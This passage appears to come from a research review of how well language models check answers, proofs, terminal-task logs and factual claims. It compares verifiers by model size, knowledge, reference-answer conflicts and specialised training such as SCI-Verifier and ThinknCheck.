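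This method can even do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It will reject every right answer and accept a wrong answer whenever the solver picks the same wrong option, which happens for half of the wrong answers if the choices are random. The verifier's balanced accuracy is then 25%. Zhou and colleagues attribute verifiers' scores below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems to this effect.

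The solver's strength mainly affected how well verifiers judged wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers' solutions often contain contradictions that are easy for a verifier to spot, while strong solvers tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on two solutions to the same problem show the difference. The problem was to find the probability that two random choices from the first six primes have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then counted the odd sums as even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. However, it accepted GPT-4o's solution, which omitted the case where both choices are 2. Qwen2.5-72B could do the necessary mathematics, since it had solved the problem when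 judging Llama's solution, but it failed to use that ability when the argument looked sound.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) also found that explanations from more accurate models were not always easier to judge. On school mathematics, three language models used as raters had much more trouble judging wrong answers from some large models than those from smaller ones. A verifier's error rates therefore depend on which solver's answers it checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises measuring them again whenever the solver changes, at least where safety depends on the verdicts.

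### When a stronger verifier stops helping

Across all the problems, verifiers that were better at solving were also better at checking, and the relationship was nearly linear. Zhou and colleagues then divided the problems by difficulty and found that this linear relationship held well only for problems of medium difficulty.

| Share of attempts that solve the problem | How checking changed as verifiers became better solvers |
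|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Little improvement; in mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% |
| 40–50% (medium) | Steady improvement, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Gradual improvement at first, then a rapid rise among the strongest solvers |

They also compared how much GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B improved results as verifiers. For each problem they took 64 solutions, kept those the verifier accepted, and measured how much more often these were right than the full set. The two verifiers gave similar improvements on the easiest and hardest problems and when the solver was strong, so the smaller Qwen2.5-7B could replace GPT-4o there. But this was only because neither helped much in those conditions, typically adding ten percentage points or less.

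A verifier can improve a weaker solver's results more than a stronger solver's. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

These results mostly come from models that did not reason at length before their verdicts. Two reasoning versions of Qwen3 caught more errors as problems became easier, which the other models had not done consistently, but they were still worse at catching strong solvers' mistakes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so verifiers may now level off at a different point.

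### A large gap on terminal tasks

The strongest evidence that small models check less well than large ones comes from tasks in which a model types commands in a terminal to configure systems, repair code or process data. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with a large one on such tasks. The small models, with 9 billion parameters each, were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The large model was GLM-5.2, which the paper lists at 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

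The small models could solve more of these tasks than they did in a single attempt. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 72.8% of first attempts and Tmax-9B on 55.1%. With 32 attempts per task, GLM-5.2 solved 92% of the tasks at least once and Tmax-9B solved 84%, so the gap fell from 17.7 points to 8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks, Tmax-9B's success rate rose from 31.5% with one attempt to 61.8% with 32, about the same as GLM-5.2's rate with one attempt.

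Suvarna and colleagues gave all three models the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. Each verifier read the logs of commands and outputs, scored every attempt from 0 to 1, and chose the highest-scoring one. The table gives the share of tasks on which the chosen attempt had succeeded. The "distance closed" rows show how much of the gap each verifier closed between choosing at random and always finding a successful attempt when there was one.

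| | Random choice | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, successful choices | 42.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 85.0% |
| TBLite, distance closed | 0% | 28% | 31% | 53% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, successful choices | 21.6% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 44.0% | 56.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, distance closed | 0% | 41% | 45% | 65% | 100% |

On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B produced at least one successful solution for 85% of the tasks but picked a successful one for only 54%. In one task from the harder set, only one of its 32 attempts worked, but it scored 31 as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the attempt that worked.

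A misplaced decision threshold can't easily explain this difference. The verifier only has to rank the attempts, so it can still choose well if it is too strict or too lenient with all of them. The models differed mainly in how well they separated successful attempts from failed ones, and the large model was clearly better at this. Better recall of facts isn't an obvious explanation either, because the logs already contained error messages and test results.

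GLM-5.2 also led, by varying margins, when the attempts came from Tmax-9B or from GLM-5.2 itself. On GLM-5.2's own attempts, it closed 74% of the distance on TBLite, compared with 32% for Tmax-9B, and 52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 47%. Neither small model did clearly worse on Qwen3.5-9B's attempts than on GLM-5.2's, so there is little sign of the own-family leniency that the 37-model survey found.

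Each set has 100 tasks or fewer, so a lead of seven to nine points in either set alone is close to what chance could produce. But GLM-5.2 came first in all six combinations of task set and solver, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, even though the combinations reuse the same tasks.

The two small models are the same size but differ in training. Extra training on terminal tasks raised success on first attempts by 13.1 points on TBLite and 9.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It improved the choice among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts by only 1.2 and 1.4 points, so learning to do the tasks evidently taught the model little about recognising correct solutions.

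### A smaller gap on mathematical proofs

The gap between models was smaller when they checked proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on judging proofs of Olympiad problems that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller of two open Qwen3.5 models (35 billion parameters) to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

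Nearly all of the difference was in false acceptances. On average, the open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, while their false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a verifier repeated the faulty argument and approved it. In other cases it filled in a missing step and then treated the proof as complete.

Naik and colleagues attributed this more to prompting than to mathematical ability. They used an automated search to develop 12 prompts, each directing the model to look for errors in a different way. With at least one of these prompts, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified 137 of 140 flawed proofs. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b also flagged 137, but only about 85% of the errors it pointed to matched those on record. The prompts were too strict to use alone, since some also caused many correct proofs to be rejected.

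The team then combined eight prompts in 12 judgements per proof and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the judgements were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the 35-billion-parameter model from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models. The comparison favours the small model, because the frontier models had neither 12 judgements per proof nor prompts chosen for accuracy. Still, the gain shows that the small model could detect many of the flaws it had first missed. The terminal study used only one prompt, so a similar search for better prompts might narrow the gap there too.

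### What changes along with size

None of these surveys varied model size alone. They show which models check well and what those models have in common, but the larger ones also differ in their training. Song and colleagues plotted their gap against pretraining compute, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The terminal study compared models from different developers, and only one of the models was large.

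Differences in training also affect comparisons within a family. Qwen3-8B may have learned to imitate Qwen3-32B, so the larger model's leniency towards the smaller one's solutions could result from distillation. A family whose smaller models were trained independently might not show the same leniency.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of models makes it look. The 21 verifiers in the size analysis come from four families, and models in one family share much of their data and methods. The 144 pairs used to test verifier gain reuse the same 12 models. Lu and colleagues also discarded outputs without a final answer in the required format. If small models produce more of these, the survey leaves out some of their worst outputs. Zhou and colleagues instead counted an unusable verdict as half an acceptance, which makes a verifier that often gives unusable verdicts look closer to chance.

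Using the same solutions for every verifier removes one of these problems, because larger and smaller verifiers then check the same errors. The terminal study did this and found the clearest advantage for a large model. Attributing that advantage to size would also require comparing small and large verifiers with the same training.

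## Experiments on what a model knows and when it trusts a given reference

The surveys couldn't establish what each verifier knew before it gave a verdict, because developers rarely disclose which facts a model saw in training or how often. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre avoided this problem by inventing facts and teaching them to models. Other researchers have instead given verifiers reference answers that contradict what the verifiers already know.

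### Teaching models invented facts

The team used Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, each in a smaller size of 3 to 4 billion parameters and a larger size of 11 to 14 billion. A language model wrote 150 facts about things that don't exist, with ten training sentences for each. The models trained on sentences such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", but never on questions about the invented disease.

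After each pass through the sentences, the team asked the model to name the cure, to confirm that Hoibalbali was right, and to reject false pairings, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. The false pairings showed whether a model had learned the fact or had only learned to mark "Hoibalbali" as correct. Some models tend to agree with any statement, so the team asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

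All eight models got better at checking the fact before they got better at stating it. For part of the training, a model could recognise Hoibalbali as the cure but not name it. This makes sense because a verdict is a choice between two words, while stating the fact means producing an unfamiliar name piece by piece. Larger models learned both skills in fewer passes. The smallest Phi model was still better at checking than at stating when training ended.

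The team then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their checking declined more slowly and then levelled off. It levelled off higher in the larger models, and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts before the switch.

Part of this size effect may come from the training settings. The team tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, separately for each model. In the second stage, the larger Llama model's rate was just over a quarter of the smaller one's, so it should have forgotten less regardless of its size. The two Qwen3 models had identical settings throughout, so they are the fairest pair for comparing sizes.

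In a third experiment, the team rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer, as if doctors had replaced Hoibalbali with another drug. The models switched to naming the new answer but could go on confirming the old one as well. The new sentences never said that the old answer was wrong. A verifier in this state would accept an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

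Outside researchers cannot control what the largest commercial models learn, so Davidson and colleagues compared facts with different amounts of web coverage. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which get the most coverage, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which get the least. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024, and web coverage generally grew over that period. The team asked the model to state each fact, confirm the true version and reject a slightly altered one. For example, they changed index values by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to ten points.

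The results followed the same order as the training experiments. The models could neither state nor check the most obscure facts. They could check but not reliably state facts with more coverage, and they could do both for facts with still more. They reached this last stage earliest for share prices, later for basketball, and never completely for the lottery. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated 50% of the scores correctly, but it confirmed 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

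The table gives averages over the three kinds of fact, with reasoning effort set to low. Within each family, the models are listed from largest to smallest.

| Model | Facts stated | True versions confirmed | False versions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
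| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |

Larger models were clearly better at checking these facts from memory. The share of the facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro could state was 29 percentage points higher than Flash Lite's. The earlier rule of thumb, that accuracy should rise half as much as knowledge, predicts a gain of about 15 points in balanced accuracy, and the measured gain was 16. Between GPT-5.4 mini and the full model, the rule predicts a gain of seven or eight points, and the measured gain was ten. On SCI-VerifyBench, by contrast, the gain from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest fell far short of the prediction.

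The rule is rough, since models can check some facts that they can't state. Still, extra knowledge seems to improve checking about as much as expected when a verifier has only its memory to rely on. The much smaller gain on the scientific items suggests that checking them depends mostly on something other than knowledge, or that the way the researchers selected the items hid the benefit.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not increase the share of facts it could state, which stayed at 45%. At medium effort it confirmed more of the true versions (90%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%), so much of the change came from accepting more versions, whether true or false. When Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't remember lottery numbers, it sometimes reasoned about the question instead. In one response it guessed that such specific numbers were a made-up test, and in another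 it assumed that they came from a real record.

The team also tested commercial models for confusion between old and new answers, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. For both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of correctly rejecting a wrong song were roughly 40% lower when it had held the same position in a nearby week than when it was another song from the top ten. Gemini 3 Flash confused songs from later weeks about as often as songs from earlier ones, so the errors seem more likely to come from mixing up dates than from failing to discard outdated facts.

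### What exposure and size each contribute

These experiments support part of the knowledge hypothesis. A model of any size needs enough exposure to a fact before it can check answers against that fact, and a large model that has rarely seen the fact may do worse than a small one that has seen it often. Size affects how quickly a model learns a fact and how well it retains the fact through later training. The capacity measurements described earlier showed how much a model can store but did not test retention.

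The models received the invented facts as short, clear sentences after their main training. Ordinary text mentions most facts less directly, so the same number of mentions would probably teach a model less.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished the real facts a model has stored from those it can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the text that led up to it. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Recall improved less, and as the models grew, more of their errors involved facts that they had stored but couldn't produce when asked.

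A verifier may still be able to use some of these facts because the answer is already in front of it. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may recall that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text, but only 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models tested, and were easier for nine. The facts a model has stored may therefore matter more for checking than those it can recall, and storage improved most with size.

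These experiments don't test whether a verifier can tell that two differently written answers are equivalent. In the invented-facts experiment, a proposed cure was either Hoibalbali or something else, and no question involved two names for the same drug, in the way that CCO and OCC both name the same molecule. A model could learn all 150 facts and still reject a correct formula written in an unusual form.

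### When the reference contradicts the model

A verifier's own knowledge can cause errors when it grades against a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced true reference answers with false ones and measured whether verifiers still graded by the reference.

One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A "plausible swap" replaced him with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a "random swap" replaced him with Joyce John II, a name taken from a different question. The verifier graded one response that matched the new reference and one that gave the original answer. Under the rules of the test, it should accept the first and reject the second, although only the second is true.

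The experiments used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (real searches), SciQ (school science) and PopQA (mostly questions about people and other named entities), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). With the original references, all 13 verifiers were at least 92% accurate on the random-swap items. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of them lost after a random swap.

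| Verifier | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
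| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Model size had no consistent effect on the loss of accuracy. The larger Llama 3.1 model lost less than the smaller one on every dataset. The larger Qwen3 model, which has more total parameters but not more active ones, lost more than the smaller one when the models did not use reasoning and less when they did, on every dataset. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss grew with size on SciQ but shrank on PopQA.

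Lee and colleagues concluded that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem. This holds for models without reasoning, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did much better than the ordinary ones. GPT-5 followed false references almost as reliably as true ones. Plausible swaps lowered performance less than random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points after plausible swaps and 48.7 after random ones.

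Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B made different kinds of errors, which accuracy alone doesn't show. On items with a swapped reference, a verifier that rejected every response would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded by the truth would score zero. On SciQ with random swaps, the 7B model scored 57%. It rejected 82% of the responses that matched the false reference and accepted only 4% of the true answers that contradicted it. The 72B model scored 35%. It rejected only 53% of the matching responses but accepted 77% of the contradicting ones. The smaller model mostly rejected anything that looked odd, while the larger one more often graded by what was true. Some of this difference was general leniency, since the larger model also accepted more wrong answers with the original reference.

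### Why knowing more can lead to more errors

A verifier that remembers Buffon won the 2006 award has to set that knowledge aside to follow a reference that names Lehmann, while one that has never heard of the award has no reason to doubt the reference. Lee and colleagues found several signs that knowledge caused the errors. When they replaced the reference with the verifier's own wrong answer, so that the two agreed, the loss on NQ-Open almost vanished. False references that named famous people caused more errors than those that named obscure ones. Questions about stable facts also caused more errors than those about quickly changing facts, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

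A simple formula helps to explain the mixed effect of model size. Let *k* be the share of questions on which a verifier has enough knowledge to identify the reference as false, and *o* the share of those on which it overrules the reference. The verifier errs on about *k* × *o* of the questions. If a larger model raises *k* from 60% to 90%, *o* has to fall by a third to keep the error rate the same. More knowledge raises the error rate and better instruction-following lowers it, so the result for a model family depends on which changes faster.

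The standard prompt told verifiers to compare a response with a "gold target", but not what to do if the target was false. A second prompt told them to use only the target and ignore outside knowledge. This cut GPT-4o's losses after random swaps by 30% to 40%, depending on the dataset, so some of the errors came from the missing instruction. But GPT-4o still lost 34 points on SciQ with the second prompt.

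Asking GPT-4o to reason first had mixed results. With random swaps, reasoning raised its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points but lowered its loss on PopQA from 27.1 to 15.7. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had relied on its own knowledge. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. The response also said Bing Russell, but the verifier noted that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the response wrong. GPT-5 and the reasoning versions of Qwen3 handled such conflicts better than a model that was only prompted to reason, possibly because they had been trained to reason.

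GPT-5's good result may not extend to every kind of conflict. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave six models passages that contradicted their beliefs and told them to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them, the largest gap of the six. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may therefore be more biased as verifiers. But they did not test GPT-5.2 as a verifier, and Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 suggests the opposite.

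Overruling the reference could also affect scores on ordinary benchmarks, where most references are right. If 2% of the references were wrong, a larger verifier that overruled all of them would score two points lower than a smaller one that followed them. That is more than the 1.2 points by which the largest Qwen3 model beat the smallest on SCI-VerifyBench. Nobody has measured how often such conflicts arise there, so this shows only that a small number could matter.

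### When the reference is wrong

Outside the experiment, it may be better for a verifier to doubt a false reference. Sun and colleagues describe a question about whether people can treat toothache at home, with "Yes" as the reference answer. The response agreed but also repeated a deliberately absurd passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. Marking it wrong broke the instructions, but few people would want a medical chatbot's verifier to approve such an answer.

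Real references have errors and gaps too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older test sets, including wrong answer keys, had carried over unchanged into newer ones. Gaps may be the more common problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that text matching against the NQ-Open answer key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of a sample.

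Such a key can do harm when used as a training reward. Yue and Vance trained a Llama model to answer questions or say "I don't know", and scored it on new questions, with 100 for a right answer and 50 for declining. Its average was 61.1 before training and 59.8 after training with the NQ-Open key. When the rewards came instead from a language model that could read the reference and, unlike literal matching, recognise a correct answer in different words, the average rose to 65.1.

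Overruling a reference can mean rejecting a response that matches it or accepting one that doesn't. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) suggests the first is rarely worthwhile. Across 624 answers, yes-or-no verdicts based on the references wrongly accepted only 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, while a mismatch is less conclusive. For 26 answers that were marked wrong based on the references but that annotators considered correct, verifiers with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while verifiers with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

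Many verifiers in the swapped-reference study made the less useful kind of error, which was to reject responses that matched the reference. After random swaps on NQ-Open, GPT-4o rejected 73% of responses that matched the false reference but accepted only 8% of true answers that contradicted it. On real data, rejecting responses that match the reference would mostly cause false rejections, and accepting so few that contradict it would recover few correct answers that the reference had missed.

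A verifier can also report its doubts separately from its verdict. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model read each question with its official answer and several responses, and flagged questions that seemed faulty. Human experts then reviewed its judgements. Of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 30 were faulty. Only about one of these had a wrong answer key, and nearly all the others had problems with the automatic grading of responses. A model with more knowledge could help find such faults, while the score would still follow the reference until a person corrected it.

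## Training small models to check answers, claims and proofs

Zheng and colleagues suggested that larger models are no better at checking partly because developers have not optimised them for verification. Researchers can test this by training a small model to verify and comparing it with much larger general models.

In an early study, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Both solvers were fine-tuned on the GSM8K dataset. To train the verifier, the researchers had the smaller solver write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained the verifier to predict the label. On a new problem, the smaller solver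 wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

This compares two whole systems, not two verifiers. The small system had 100 attempts at each problem and the large model had one. Writing and scoring 100 solutions took about seven times as much computation as a single answer from the large model, by a rough count of the parameters used per token.

Verifier size also mattered less than generator size. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the verifiers may often have relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking thoroughly. Consistent with this, results improved as the number of candidate solutions rose to 400 and then got worse, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

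### How SCI-Verifier learned to compare answers

Zheng and colleagues trained two verifiers, called SCI-Verifier, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They began with about 14,000 items left over from building their benchmark, most of them labelled by models and the rest by people. They dropped items on which the models disagreed strongly, because those labels were less reliable. As a result, the training set probably lacks many of the hardest cases.

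Large models then wrote explanations of the verdicts, and the team kept only the short, well-structured ones. If a model reasoned at length before answering, they kept only its closing summary. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on these explanations, which taught them a fixed format and basic verification.

The last step was reinforcement learning with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The model judges the same item several times, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

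*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose three of four attempts give the right verdict and earn 1, while the other earns 0. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 0.58, and the wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item. DAPO therefore filters out items that are too easy. It also filters out very difficult items, which can make training unstable.

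Zheng and colleagues balanced the two labels and added a length penalty to the reward. The penalty is zero up to a set length and grows steadily over a buffer, beyond which responses are ruled out. The finished 4B verifier wrote about 485 tokens per verdict on SCI-VerifyBench, a third as many as Qwen3-4B.

### Level with GPT-5 on three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | SCI-Verifier-4B | SCI-Verifier-8B | GPT-5 |
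|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-VerifyBench | 74.44% | 85.40% | 86.28% | 84.92% |
| VerifierBench | 84.42% | 92.37% | 93.01% | 91.80% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 83.40% | 88.90% | 90.30% | 90.40% |

Every gap between a trained verifier and GPT-5 in this table is small enough to be due to chance. The ranking on SCI-VerifyBench may also depend on the benchmark's version. GPT-5 scored 88.92% on the later version, higher than either trained verifier scored in the preprint, although the verifiers' scores may have changed too.

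The 11-point gain over Qwen3-4B on SCI-VerifyBench is partly due to the training and test items coming from the same pipeline, which used the same response-writing models, rewriting prompts and rule for equivalence for both. The two sets share no items, but each rewritten question had five alternative answers, so a split by item could have put some answers to a question in the training set and others in the test set. Qwen3-4B's score is also uncertain, since Feng and colleagues measured it at 82.0%.

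The other two benchmarks are better evidence that the verifier learned the task. Its gains over Qwen3-4B were smaller on these, at 8.0 and 5.5 points, but too large to be due to chance. On VerifyBench-Hard, the trained 4B model matched the best untrained Qwen3 model, which has 30 billion parameters.

The F1 scores on VerifierBench allow a rough estimate of the error rates, using the earlier method, which treats right answers as the target class. By this estimate, Qwen3-4B rejected about 9% of right answers and accepted 21% of wrong ones, while SCI-Verifier-4B rejected about 7% and accepted 9%. SCI-Verifier-4B's separation was about 2.9, compared with 2.1 for Qwen3-4B and 2.4 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Changing the decision threshold alone would not produce this improvement.

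The 8B verifier and GPT-5 differed by only one point in accuracy but made nearly opposite errors. The 8B verifier rejected under 1% of right answers and accepted about 13% of wrong ones, while GPT-5 rejected 17% of right answers and accepted under 1% of wrong ones. This difference in errors would matter more than the accuracy gap to someone choosing a source of training rewards.

The 4B verifier's lead over Qwen3-4B varied by subject, from 17.6 points in physics and 13.0 in mathematics to 10.6 in general questions, 9.8 in biology and only 3.8 in chemistry. Zheng and colleagues note that physics and mathematics need complex rewriting, such as factoring and series expansions, while the other subjects are more straightforward for a model with the necessary knowledge. The training therefore seems to have helped most where a verifier has to do this rewriting. The 14,000 examples probably taught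 the model little chemistry, and gpt-oss-120b still scored higher than both trained verifiers in that subject.

### Training stage, data and reasoning

Zheng and colleagues trained several variants to see which parts of the method mattered. Fine-tuning alone gave fairly strong results. Reinforcement learning worked well on a model that could already reason but poorly when applied directly to a base model. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best, especially across different benchmarks.

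They also replaced their training data with a public set of more than 180,000 examples for training reward models. Fine-tuning on it gave reasonable results, but reinforcement learning added little, which the team attributed to the data's uneven quality. Training on their own set, which is less than a tenth of the size, gave better results on all three benchmarks. One of those benchmarks is also their own, so part of the advantage may again come from the shared pipeline.

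Training the model to reason before giving a verdict made it much more accurate than training it on the same data to give only a verdict. But when the team fine-tuned a model on the large models' complete reasoning instead of short explanations, its outputs became much longer and no more accurate.

Training also made SCI-Verifier less dependent on the prompt. Switching to the shorter prompt adapted from xVerify changed its scores by less than a point on both benchmarks tested, while one general model lost 13 points on VerifyBench-Hard. This is consistent with general models needing the task criterion stated in the prompt and SCI-Verifier having learned it in training. Not all training has this effect, since CompassVerifier, another trained family, lost 3.6 to 7.3 points on VerifyBench-Hard after the same change.

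### Other trained verifiers

Li and colleagues compared several trained verifiers with general models on their own benchmark, also called VerifyBench. It has 3,989 university-level or competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one long response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. People with expertise in each subject labelled the responses, and 45% were correct.

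The comparison included xVerify, a family of trained verifiers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy when verifiers read the complete response and could write at most either 8 or about 4,000 tokens. A dash means the verifier gave no valid verdict within the limit.

| Verifier | Trained to verify | 8 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | 88.8% | 88.6% |
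| xVerify-9B | Yes | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| general-verifier | Yes | – | 79.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | – | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | – | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | – | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | – | 84.7% |

When verifiers had to answer almost immediately, even the smallest xVerify model beat a general model more than sixty times its size. When allowed to reason at length, Qwen3-14B matched the best xVerify model, but Qwen3-32B did much worse, possibly because the output limit cut off some of its reasoning. On VerifierBench, the largest Qwen3 model averaged about 5,000 tokens per verdict. The other two trained verifiers scored lower than most of the general models, so training for verification does not guarantee a good verifier.

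Every model in this comparison received xVerify's prompt, which may have favoured the xVerify models. xVerify lost its lead on the benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues ran. The 8B version scored 75.2% on SCI-VerifyBench, about the same as Qwen3-8B, and its 78.0% on VerifierBench was the lowest score of any model they tested. It gave its verdicts without reasoning, which the ablations suggest hurts performance on such items.

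Most of xVerify's remaining weakness was in mathematics, where its models accepted only 54% to 65% of correct answers, compared with 80% for Qwen3-14B. Li and colleagues concluded that trained verifiers tend to be strict and can miss valid answers in unfamiliar forms. They recommended training verifiers on more varied answer forms.

General models can be good at recognising equivalent mathematical expressions without special training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with a program that applies fixed algebraic rules. The program could fail to match −4*ni* with −4*in*, for example. Human annotators sided with o3 in 94% of the 168 cases where the two disagreed, though this set is demanding for the program because it contains only disagreements.

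Large general models can still be inconsistent. When Aggarwal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to compare answers in pairs, it sometimes judged A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C but not A equivalent to C. They also found that a smaller trained judge provided better training rewards than gpt-oss-120b did with only a prompt. The judge worked best when trained on responses from the model it would later reward, so some of what a verifier learns may be specific to one solver's answers.

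### A claim checker with one billion parameters

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a much smaller model to decide whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and a verdict for each of 30,400 development examples from LLMAggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine collections of claims and documents. The researchers kept the 24,100 examples whose verdicts matched the original labels, then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to write similar reasoning before its own verdict.

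| Verifier | Balanced accuracy on LLMAggreFact | Balanced accuracy on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 55.7% | – |
| Gemma 3 1B, prompted to reason | 51.4% | – |
| ThinknCheck, trained without reasoning | 57.5% | 21.7% |
| ThinknCheck, trained with reasoning | 78.1% | 64.7% |
| AlignScore (355M) | 70.4% | – |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 77.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | – |

The version trained to reason scored 20.6 points higher than the version trained to give only a verdict. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o and MiniCheck, a trained verifier seven times its size. The training and test claims came from the same nine sources, so this model, like SCI-Verifier, was tested on material similar to its training data.

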